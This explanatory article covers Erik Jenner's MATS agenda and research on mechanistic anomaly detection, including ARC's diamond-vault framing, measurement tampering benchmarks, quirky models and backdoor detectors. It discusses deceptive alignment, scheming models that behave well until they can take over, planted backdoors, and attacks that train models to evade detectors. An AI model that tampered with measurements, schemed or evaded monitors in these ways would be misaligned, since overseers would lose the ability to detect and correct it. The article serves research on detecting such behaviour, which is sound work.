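# Erik Jenner's MATS research agenda on mechanistic anomaly detection

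## The stream page and what followed from it

Erik Jenner's MATS research agenda is a set of directions for studying the inner workings of neural networks. Jenner, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, offered it to new AI safety researchers in the winter of 2023–24. He wanted faster ways to work out what a network computes, coarser explanations that could cover more complicated behaviour, and detectors that flag unusual internal processing without anyone having to understand it. This last task is called mechanistic anomaly detection, and in April 2024 Jenner and two collaborators published a list of twelve projects on it.

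MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. More than 527 researchers have trained there since late 2021, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, and the main programme now lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley and London. It is organised into streams, each with one or a few mentors and a research agenda that their scholars work on. MATS compares applying to a stream with applying to a PhD supervisor.

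Jenner's proposal requires a few terms. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Anyone with access to the model can read all of these numbers, but they aren't labelled with what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. At its most ambitious, this means specifying the computation completely, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). Most work is narrower. Researchers pick one behaviour, such as a language model's ability to name the right person at the end of a sentence about two people, and look for the circuit, which is the part of the network that they claim carries it out. They can test the claim by replacing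 the activations outside the circuit with activations from other inputs and checking whether the behaviour persists.

### What Jenner offered

MATS listed Jenner on its *Concept-Based Interpretability* page with two other mentors, Stephen Casper and Jessica Rumbelow. It introduced all three by asking whether researchers could find structures in a model that correspond to "goals" or dangerous capabilities and surgically alter them. This question fits Casper's interest in model editing fairly well but describes Jenner's plans only loosely. Each mentor ran a separate agenda with separate admissions.

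Jenner's argument started from researchers' access to all the internals of their own models. He called this access a big advantage and thought that existing techniques left much of it unused. He also thought that safety might come to depend on it if deceptive alignment turned out to be a problem in practice. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other aim of its own, so its overseers learn little from watching its behaviour.

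Circuit research was the obvious way to use the internals, but Jenner judged that for now it was "far from being practically useful". He thought researchers could either speed it up a great deal, for example through automation, or bet on something else. He offered no evidence for his judgement of circuit research in that short text, but later work from the same MATS cohort gives it some support. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, which MATS lists among that winter's papers, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso took three circuits from the literature and searched for the inputs on which each circuit and the full model disagreed most. Two of the three circuits failed to match the model even on ordinary inputs from the task they were supposed to explain.

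One of the other bets was mechanistic anomaly detection. Jenner thought it might bring benefits similar to those of interpretability without requiring humans to understand the model. An overseer who wants to know whether a model is about to do something bad may not need to follow its reasoning if a detector can flag when that reasoning is of an unfamiliar kind. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that set it out in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

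The remaining bet, high-level interpretability, still aims for explanations that humans can understand, but Jenner was willing to accept explanations less precise than circuits if they covered more complex behaviours. He expected abstractions of computations to help with all of this. An abstraction here is a simpler computation whose steps correspond to those of a more detailed one, as a flow chart may correspond to a program. Jenner had posted a research agenda on formalising such abstractions in February 2023, so this part of the offer continued his earlier work. He did not require work on abstractions, and was also interested in ways of detecting anomalies that do not rely directly on them.

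Jenner described most of his research as a mix of conceptual and empirical work. A scholar might come up with an idea, look for a theoretical counterexample, and implement the idea if it still looked promising. The ideal candidate therefore had strong programming skills (preferably in Python), significant experience with deep learning projects, a strong grounding in mathematics, computer science and machine learning, and some research experience in a quantitative field. Jenner added that a good candidate might be especially strong in only some of these.

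Jenner expected to be "a pretty hands-on mentor". He planned to meet each scholar for an hour a week, hold regular team meetings, usually answer Slack messages within a day, and give detailed feedback on drafts. He had project suggestions, but wanted scholars to develop their own precise project within the broad areas above.

For the selection questions, applicants wrote two answers of about 400 to 800 words, each estimated to take two hours. The topics included how promising anomaly detection or interpretability is as an approach to alignment, and which behaviour of a neural network the applicant would be excited to see explained. Another question asked applicants to describe a possible task for an anomaly detection benchmark, a standard test for comparing detectors. This question was practical because the field had few such benchmarks, and in April 2024 Jenner was still asking other researchers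 for more.

His entry describes these broad directions but lists no individual projects. It also does not mention learned search, in which a network considers future moves or states without having been programmed to, although Jenner published a study of this in a chess-playing network in June 2024.

### The list of April 2024

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels posted *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* on the forum LessWrong on 3 April 2024. It lists twelve research directions, some of which they were already working on or planning to work on. Jenner wrote most of the text. The post covers only the anomaly detection part of the stream and treats interpretability and abstractions as possible tools for it. The directions are in no particular order. Five are mainly about tasks, five about methods, and two about whether a detector still works under attack.

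A good example of a task is detecting measurement tampering, where an AI makes measurements look good even though the thing they are meant to measure is not. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had published a benchmark for this. Jenner and colleagues thought most of the methods tried on it were simple and that better ones probably existed. They also wanted harder tasks, but only ones that there were strong reasons to think solvable in principle, so that failure would count against the whole approach.

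They had similar hopes for backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Much existing work tries to extract the trigger from the model, which is difficult. They proposed asking only whether a given input sets off the backdoor, which is more tractable and arguably sufficient for safety. A third task would use behaviours already present in ordinary pretrained models, so that the researchers would not have to insert an artificial one.

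One of the tasks concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to seize power. Backdoors are similar in that the bad behaviour is rare and even one failure may be too many. But an experimenter who plants a backdoor trains the model to misbehave, whereas a schemer might misbehave without ever having done so in training. Further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors but no use against a schemer, because in that case the trusted data are the normal training data, on which the model already behaves well. Jenner and colleagues suggested that inputs built to fool a model, or cases where a superficial pattern that the model relied on stops holding, might resemble scheming more closely. They also proposed studying what makes detection tasks hard, such as whether the detector's designers have any unlabelled suspect data and how much harmless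 new inputs differ from the trusted ones.

Several of the proposed methods would use interpretability. One was to use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Running a simple anomaly detector on these features and checking whether its score improves is much easier than judging whether the features are good explanations, so the benchmark would test the autoencoder as well as the detector. Detectors could also help with interpretability. Many can identify what is unusual about an input's activations, such as a large value in one direction, and a researcher could then try to find out what that direction represents. Jenner and colleagues also wanted to try interpretability methods on detection tasks more generally, and to use abstractions as a working definition of a "mechanism". Abstractions looked less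 general than ARC's approach but were usable at scale straight away.

A fifth method addresses the problem that many different explanations may fit a model's behaviour on the trusted data, and some of them will be too loose to exclude anything. The detector should therefore search for an explanation that works on all the trusted data but fails on the new input, and flag the input if it finds one. This makes the detector stricter, but how strict depends on the range of explanations it searches, which the authors left open.

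The two robustness tests are the closest to Jenner's later work. In one, researchers would attack a detector by training the model to evade it or by searching for inputs it misses. In the other, they would use the detector as a training signal, for example to teach a model not to tamper with measurements, and then check whether the model had stopped tampering or had learned to hide it. The authors conceded that many such attacks would demand more robustness than some applications need, and regarded them as conservative tests.

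They argued for this work partly because, as of April 2024, they knew of very few people studying the problem empirically. ARC's work was mainly theoretical, Redwood had no concrete plans to follow up its benchmark, and EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, had run an experiment in a paper mostly about something else. They also thought benchmarks would be much easier to make for anomaly detection than for interpretability, where success depends on some notion of human understanding. One concern they called serious was that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for the realistic case, and that this might be hard to detect. Their remedy was to use many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and look for methods that do well on all of them. This lowers the risk but doesn't help with difficulties nobody has thought to include.

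### Scholars and collaborators

The stream page is undated but fairly certainly belongs to the Winter 2023–24 cohort. Jenner, Casper and Rumbelow all mentored at MATS for the first time that winter, and one of Rumbelow's selection questions on the page matches, word for word, a question that applicants answered then. The cohort had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. Its research phase ran in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024, and Jenner led a workshop there on making research ideas concrete.

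It is much less clear what his scholars did. MATS lists 19 papers for the cohort, but Jenner is an author of none, and none can be attributed to his stream. This doesn't show that the stream produced nothing, because the list is obviously selective or incomplete for a cohort of 63 scholars, and a ten-week project can easily end without a paper. His MATS biography, *Erik Jenner*, mentions "over a dozen mentees" across MATS, CHAI internships and other programmes, but doesn't name any.

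Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels, who wrote the April 2024 list with Jenner, could have been MATS scholars, but in the post the three describe themselves only as collaborating on the research direction. The post appeared less than three weeks after the research phase ended. Rehnberg was at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and his involvement began before the scholars arrived. NAISS's *Machine Learning Safety* (2023), a grant of computing time from Sweden's academic supercomputing organisation, started on 18 October 2023. Its main initial purpose was to develop a benchmark with *cupbearer*, a software library for anomaly detection in Jenner's GitHub account. The repository was created in March 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *cupbearer* entry. Daniels describes himself as a PhD student at UMass Amherst.

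The only documented link to a scholar in the cohort is small. Jenner and colleagues credit Jordan Taylor with the idea of interpreting the anomalies a detector finds, and thank him for comments on the draft. Taylor's own paper on the MATS list, written with Lee Sharkey and others, is about sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI's later experiments were also outside the stream and were not a MATS scholar project, though Jenner clearly influenced them. The team worked from its own copy of *cupbearer* and thanks Jenner for discussion, ideas and code in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*.

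### The Google DeepMind stream

Jenner joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team in February 2025 and still listed that position in July 2026. Before leaving CHAI, he worked on stress-testing white-box monitors, which check a model's internals for signs of trouble. According to MATS, his focus at DeepMind is AI control, which means keeping a model's actions safe even if it is working against its overseers.

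By May 2026, the web address for Jenner's stream led to a different one, MATS's *Roland S. Zimmermann (GDM stream)*. Zimmermann, the only mentor listed, is a researcher on the same DeepMind team as Jenner. The stream covers monitoring, stress-testing and evaluations, with a focus on scheming. Its scholars might build environments for testing monitors, train models to show dangerous behaviour on purpose, or check whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The page no longer mentions circuits, abstractions or the term mechanistic anomaly detection. Part of the old concern remains in the plans to develop better white-box monitors and attack them, which resemble the robustness tests of April 2024.

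Jenner had encouraged his scholars to develop their own projects. In the DeepMind stream, mentors now propose the projects, and scholars work on them in teams of two or three. MATS tells applicants not to expect to pursue their own research idea.

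## Setting up an anomaly detection problem

Jenner asked his applicants to invent a task for an anomaly detection benchmark, which requires some idea of what counts as an anomaly. ARC's 2022 account starts with a diamond in a vault. Several cameras film the diamond, and a machine learning system predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner could use these predictions to choose a security plan after which the diamond would still appear on camera. But the footage would look the same if a robber took the diamond and left a fake, or tampered with the cameras.

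The predictor probably represents the difference somewhere. In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) imagines a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera but leaves some of the real background showing. A model that correctly predicts the resulting image presumably represents the screen. Getting a model to report such information, even where humans can't check it, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The obvious approach is to train a second network, a reporter, on questions about the vault that humans have answered. But this training doesn't favor an honest reporter, which translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, over a "human simulator", which works out what a human would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage fools humans, and those are the cases where the owner needs the honest reporter.

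ARC tries to solve this by asking why the diamond appears on camera. The owner collects situations without tampering and looks for an explanation, π, of why the model predicts that the cameras agree and the diamond stays put from frame to frame. For a model that simulates physics, π might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that barely changes. The owner then tests whether π also explains the image on a new input. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, it doesn't, because the atoms changed and the image stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy fails the test, since atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to restore the same arrangement. ARC thought it might be impossible to steal the diamond and have it still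 appear on camera for the normal reason.

The explanation has to concern the model's weights and inputs. The model also predicts a diamond because its training rewarded accurate predictions, but this explanation applies equally when the model accurately predicts tampered footage.

### How much the normal reasons explain

ARC states the general problem using a function f from inputs to numbers. The function combines the AI model with some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. On a training set D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x∗, ARC asks how much of the deviation f(x∗) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new reasons.

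For example, let f = a + b. On D, a is 0 or 10 equally often and b is always 0, so E[f] is 5 and all the variation in f comes from a. Two new inputs both give an output of 10. Each term's contribution is its value minus its average on D.

| Input (a, b) | f | Deviation | From a | From b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | +5 | −5 | +10 |

These inputs all produce an output of 10, which is common on D. But for (0, 10), a lowers the output and the whole increase comes from b, which was never active on D. Attributing the output to a and b is easy here because they are added together, but a neural network combines its internal quantities nonlinearly, so ARC needs a more general attribution method.

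Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while MAD looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, described the ordinary kind to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 with the example of a factory that measures its widgets and rejects any that lie several standard deviations from the average. To see the difference, suppose that the inputs in the illustration also include a third number, c, which f ignores. An input with a = 10, b = 0 and an enormous c is an outlier, but f processes it in the usual way. An input can also look normal but be handled unusually. Filan raised the case of a model that would behave well until day 50 and then take over. If its training covers only the first 40 days, day 50 looks like just another date. Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training must include the fact that its check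 of the date always came out the same way, which is no longer true on day 50.

Behaviour usually has many causes, and D may not be perfectly clean, so ARC proposed a conservative rule. For example, mechanisms A, B and C might account for 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. The owner is confident that bad mechanisms account for less than 1% of cases but doesn't know which ones they are. The good mechanisms must then cover at least 99% of cases, so they could be either A and B or all three. The detector raises an alarm if C produces the image on a new input, because A and B alone can't explain it. An image produced by B passes because both candidate sets include B. The rule works badly if normal behaviour consists of very many small mechanisms, since each is then as rare as tampering.

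### Jenner's version

Jenner's practical version of the problem involves a model f, a distribution of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a distribution of untrusted inputs to classify. The detector's designers have access to f and a set of trusted inputs. They may also have some untrusted inputs, but not labels marking them as normal or anomalous, which would make this ordinary supervised learning. The setup does not formally define a reason, and it leaves what counts as an anomalous mechanism to intuition. Jenner and colleagues thought that finding a definition was arguably the biggest part of the problem. Other researchers have since offered working definitions. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far a set of trusted samples can explain the model's output, and treats a failure to explain it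 as the sign of an anomaly.

To show that a detector could work without human understanding, Jenner started with interpretability and then removed the need for humans to understand the model. The vault predictor might, for example, first compute a state of the world (diamond safe, diamond stolen behind a screen, or diamond stolen with no screen) and then produce the matching image. Researchers study it only on inputs that they are sure involve no tampering, and they diagram the parts that matter on those inputs. They don't know what the predictor's other parts do. On a normal input, they can explain the value at each step of the diagram from the steps before it, but on a tampered input they can't, because something outside the diagram has affected the result. This check doesn't use the researchers' names for the steps, so an algorithm could find the diagram and apply the check without anyone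 knowing what the parts represent.

The example is tidy because it has separate parts for tampering. ARC expected honest and deceptive answers to involve the same parts of a model, but hoped that the causes of variation in those answers would still differ. For example, a model's answers might vary with its beliefs about the world during training, and with its strategy later.

ARC suggested several test problems that researchers could already build. In one of them, backdoor attack detection, a model learns a task on a clean dataset and also learns to output large numbers on a second, backdoor dataset. The detector has to decide whether a large output is due to the backdoor. This setting has two clearly different mechanisms, and it is easy to check whether a detector works. Researchers can also make it very hard by having the defender commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses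 how to insert the backdoor.

Natural mechanism distinction needs no planted behaviour. For example, a language model might write a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the model hasn't learned the answer or because it represents the character as ignorant. A detector given many examples of one cause should flag examples of the other.

ARC also described toy worlds that are closer to ELK. One uses the Game of Life, a simulation in which small patterns called gliders travel across a grid. Two sensors normally fire 200 steps apart because a single glider passes both. The detector should flag cases where two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

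### ARC's theory since 2022

Jenner and colleagues meant their experiments to complement ARC's theoretical work, which in 2022 had three tasks: defining what an explanation is, using explanations to detect anomalies, and finding explanations for real networks.

ARC turned to heuristic arguments for the definition. These are weaker than proofs and open to revision, and mathematicians already use them informally. For example, nobody has proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but the known density of primes makes this likely if one presumes that each number in a pair is prime independently of the other. Anyone who finds a correlation that such an estimate ignored can revise it. For detection, ARC was working on backdoors in the special case where tracking covariances from layer to layer accurately predicts how much a model's output varies. It thought finding explanations would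 be quite difficult and might well be impossible.

Jenner and colleagues did not want to wait for a principled definition. Their benchmarks and detectors could also serve as test beds and baselines if the theory produced practical algorithms. ARC had its own reason to welcome such experiments, since it thought existing models already posed hard anomaly detection problems but no hard instances of ELK.

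In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its theory around a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Under its "matching sampling principle", an algorithm with a good explanation of a network should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same computing time. The main benefit would be for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, multiplying the chances gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, while random testing would take around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this. The estimate must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the algorithm may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

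Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for one simple type of network. Their algorithms start from the known distribution of the inputs and approximate the distribution of the activations at each layer in turn. They track averages, covariances and, for greater accuracy, higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, they beat random sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. However, the networks had random weights and so contained no learned mechanisms to explain. The algorithms also estimate only E[f], the baseline in ARC's formula. Dividing a deviation from that baseline into normal and novel reasons is a separate problem.

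The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has largely set that problem aside. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher speaking only for himself, lists MAD as an optional part of ARC's plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on why models perform well. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, also expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. ARC is betting that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, but in *Returning to ARC* (2026) Christiano considers this less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

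### Objections from a former member

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of the plan. His biggest worry concerned facts that a model simply picks up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. Matolcsi argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that a search for explanations therefore has to accept some regularities as brute facts. But if it can also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact, it will miss a model that behaves nicely for strategic reasons.

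A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the organisation now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone. It would assume only facts about the input data, preferably simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but the supposed fact that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. This answer seems reasonable in principle, but the researcher admitted that it makes the plan more ambitious. ARC does not expect to test the plan until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

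Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could draw the line between normal and anomalous reasons in the right place. For example, a robber might attack with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI might save the diamond with a swarm of its own. The diamond would be safe for a reason that never came up in training, so the detector could raise a false alarm. ARC had anticipated this problem in 2022 and proposed using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A safe diamond makes both the camera and the plate look right, however it was kept safe. A robber who has taken it must make both readings look right some other way. The detector should therefore check whether the readings agree because of the same intermediate fact as in training.

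The version Matolcsi knew deletes some of the AI's planned actions and checks whether the predicted sensor readings still agree. If the AI planned to tamper with the sensors, the remaining actions might fool only one of the two, and the readings would then disagree. But deleting half of a plan to protect the sensors from a tampering robber would also make the readings disagree, so an honest AI could fail the test. Matolcsi knew of no solution, though he said he might have misunderstood the proposal.

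A scheming model raises the same difficulty about how broadly to define a reason. On a broad definition, it takes over for the same reason it had always behaved well, which is to gain power. Jenner had noticed this, and argued that an adequate explanation must also cover why the model considered good behaviour useful. That explanation should include the model's belief that it could not yet succeed, so it would fail once the belief changed. However, a detector that distinguishes reasons this finely will also react to harmless changes. Xu conceded that flagging every check that was constant in training could make a model count as anomalous merely because the year had changed. Matolcsi saw no good argument that a suitable middle ground must exist, and one of ARC's researchers counted false alarms among his most serious objections.

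### If the normal mechanism simulates humans

A reader of Jenner's introduction raised a more basic problem. The model may have learned to predict what the camera shows or what a human would believe, rather than whether the diamond is there. These predictions all agree on the trusted data. The detector would then learn the human simulator as the normal mechanism. On a tampered input, the same mechanism would produce the same reassuring answer, so the detector would find no anomaly. Someone who could interpret the mechanism might notice that it represents human observers, but MAD was supposed to make such interpretation unnecessary.

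Jenner agreed that he had glossed over this. He replied that a detector may still be useful without generalising beyond its trusted distribution. If humans can rule out tampering with enough effort, they may be able to check so wide a range of cases that flagging everything outside it is acceptable. This would mainly help with rare, high-stakes failures. Xu told Filan that, as a rough estimate, if the detector flags every mechanism absent from a million trusted samples, and new inputs come from the same distribution, about one in a million new inputs should trigger a false alarm.

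The problem is harder if humans can verify only easy cases and the detector must generalise from them to difficult ones. Jenner accepted that this needs something extra, which could be interpretability after all. It could also be ARC's idea of comparing sensors, and Redwood had tried a practical method based on a similar intuition in its work on measurement tampering. Such methods rely on assumptions about which solutions networks tend to learn, and Jenner was "far from confident" that they would work. He still found them more promising than hoping that normal training would produce an honest reporter, and he thought that solving measurement tampering through interpretability was speculative too.

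## Building and testing detectors

A designer can build a detector without first settling what a reason is. The designer chooses a task, a set of trusted inputs, some quantities inside the model to record, a score for how far a new input differs from the trusted ones, and a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.

Jenner's software library, *cupbearer*, lets any detector that follows its interface run on any of its tasks, so a researcher with a new method or task doesn't have to rewrite the training and evaluation code. The name refers to the servant who tastes a king's wine for poison. The library came with few ready-made tasks and detectors. Its last listed code change dates from January 2025.

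Researchers need to know for certain which inputs in a test task are anomalous, so they usually plant the anomalies themselves. They may give a model a backdoor, write examples in which someone has tampered with the measurements, or train a "quirky" model that answers differently for different named characters. They usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen anomalous input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

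The trusted inputs define what is normal, so the model's outputs on them must be both correct and produced in the normal way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests this on a backdoored image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of one version of the detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The amount of trusted data mattered less, since 50 clean images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. Trusted inputs may also be easier than the ones the detector has to classify.

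### A Gaussian detector

Suppose the designer records two activations, x and y, on the trusted inputs. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The designer fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to these values and scores new inputs by their Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from the mean, measured relative to how much the trusted data vary in that direction. For these two activations, the squared distance is

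d² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19,

where 1.8 is twice the correlation and 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². If the Gaussian fits well, 99% of normal inputs have a squared distance below 9.2, which can serve as the threshold.

| Input (x, y) | Calculation | d² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 | 2.4 | Passes |
| (1.5, −1.5) | (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 | 45 | Alarm |

In both inputs, each activation is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, which is not unusual. A detector that checked the activations one at a time would flag neither input. The input (1.5, −1.5) stands out only because its activations moved in opposite directions.

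In real models, a layer can have thousands of activations, often more than there are trusted inputs. The trusted data then don't vary in some directions, so the formula would divide by zero. Researchers drop these directions or adjust the estimated covariance. The activations also may not follow a bell curve. An alternative score, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are.

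A more basic limitation is that the distance ignores whether an unusual activation affects the output. In the earlier example of f = a + b, a model might represent the irrelevant number c, and a very large c would then set off an alarm. A detector that weights each part of the network by its effect on the output should in principle avoid this. EleutherAI's experiments, described below, compared such detectors with ones that use only activations.

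### Redwood's measurement tampering benchmark

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned ARC's vault into short Python programs. A list contains a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run code that may change the list. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are positive because an equally hard rock remains and the protector's code has already overwritten the shine and description measurements. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the measurements are right.

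They built four datasets of this kind:

| Dataset | Measurements | What they are meant to show | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three properties of the vault | The diamond is still there | 25,000 in each of 8 versions |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's predictions of three audit results | An AI in the story really meets its profit target | 3,825 |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | The original text met a given condition | 5,313 |
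| Function correctness | Results of test cases | A program is correct | 113,560 |

Each dataset has a trusted part where the measurements always match the truth. In the diamond dataset, this part uses 29 simple templates for the actions, none of which leads to tampering. The untrusted part adds 76 harder templates. Of its 20,000 examples, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives. A language model first learns to predict the measurements, including tampered ones. The task is then to turn the model into a classifier that separates real from fake positives without seeing the true labels for the untrusted part.

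A simple baseline is to train the model on trusted examples and hope that it learns to recognise diamonds rather than positive measurements. Roger and colleagues also used ARC's idea of comparing sensors. If the measurements disagree, something like tampering has probably happened, so they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise disagreement. They hoped that successful tampering would produce similar activations even though the measurements agree.

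This probe did best on the stories, though it was still far from perfect there, and it beat the simple baselines on text properties. No technique improved significantly on the baselines on function correctness. On the diamonds, four techniques beat the baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they did nearly as well as a probe trained on the true labels.

The failures are difficult to interpret. The models predicted whether all measurements would be positive with an AUROC of 0.93 for the diamonds and 0.91 for the stories, but only 0.75 for text properties and 0.80 for function correctness. A model that predicts the measurements badly may not represent tampering well enough for any detector to find it. The two harder datasets also lack failed attempts at tampering that leave strong evidence behind, which Roger and colleagues thought made them considerably less realistic.

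Later in 2023, Redwood's researchers argued that detecting measurement tampering was a special case of training strong models on labels from weaker ones, and was more likely to succeed than the general case. The measurement tampering benchmark has had little direct follow-up in the detection research discussed here, where the main experiments since then have used quirky models and backdoors.

### EleutherAI's quirky models

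EleutherAI introduced quirky models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). A quirky model answers accurately when the prompt names Alice, but uses a fixed, unreliable rule when it names Bob. On addition problems, for example, its rule for Bob is to raise the first digit of the correct sum by one. The detector has to flag Bob's examples after seeing only Alice's.

The 2023 detector used probes at every layer to predict the model's answer. It combined their outputs into one list of numbers, fitted a Gaussian to Alice's easy questions, and used the Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95. But the name "Alice" appeared in every trusted prompt, so a detector could succeed by flagging prompts without it. The team therefore created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and tested detectors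 on names that weren't in the trusted data, which made detection harder on most tasks.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used this version with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model separately on each task. They took the trusted questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter.

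Their mechanistic detectors relied on attribution patching, which quickly approximates how the model's answer would change if part of the network had different activations. For example, they estimated how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head, which moves information between words, produced its average output instead. A variant called probe shift estimated how much such changes would reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's answer.

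None of these methods consistently outperformed using the activations themselves. On Mistral, the best average AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.852 for probe shift, 0.850 for attribution and 0.846 for activations. On Llama, activations led with 0.762, against 0.737 for probe shift and 0.730 for attribution. The team's earlier Mistral results had favoured activations more clearly, with 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance, but the 2025 paper gives 0.816 for the same combination. Attribution did help on some individual tasks. In the earlier experiments, it did notably better than activations on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

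Johnston and colleagues also tried features from sparse autoencoders, as Jenner had proposed in April 2024. On Llama, these features scored at most 0.737, slightly below the 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on ordinary activations. The comparison isn't decisive because the autoencoders came from the original model rather than its quirky versions.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average and best AUROC for each task, apparently counting only detectors that score inputs one at a time.

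| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
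| Sentence inference | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Detection was easy on arithmetic for both models, but on the other tasks, detectors for Llama were often close to chance. Some of these failures occurred because Llama never properly learned to treat the characters differently on science questions and hemispheres, so there was little to detect. The science dataset was also flawed, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" among the easy questions and "false" among the hard ones. But detection was also poor on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn the quirky behaviour. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They thought such methods might be useful in low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes ones probably needed better detectors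 and better evaluations.

It is also unclear whether detection gets harder as models improve. Llama is the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and other researchers had found anomalies easier to detect in larger models.

Scoring a whole batch of test inputs together sometimes helped. The best method rescales the batch so that trusted data would vary equally in every direction, then looks for a direction in which the batch varies much more. Inputs far out in that direction get a higher score. EleutherAI credits Jenner with this method, which averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Two other batch methods scored 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral, below the best detectors that took inputs one at a time. Batches should help most when many anomalies share one mechanism, as Bob's answers do. They are less suitable for catching an anomaly the first time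 it occurs.

### Functional attribution and backdoors

Researchers have shown that models and inputs can evade detectors that read activations, so detectors based on other signals are valuable. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a detector that makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records how well the model still supports its original answer to the input being tested, and how well it performs on the trusted inputs. If the tested input relies on the same mechanisms as some trusted inputs, these values should rise and fall together, so a low correlation suggests an anomaly.

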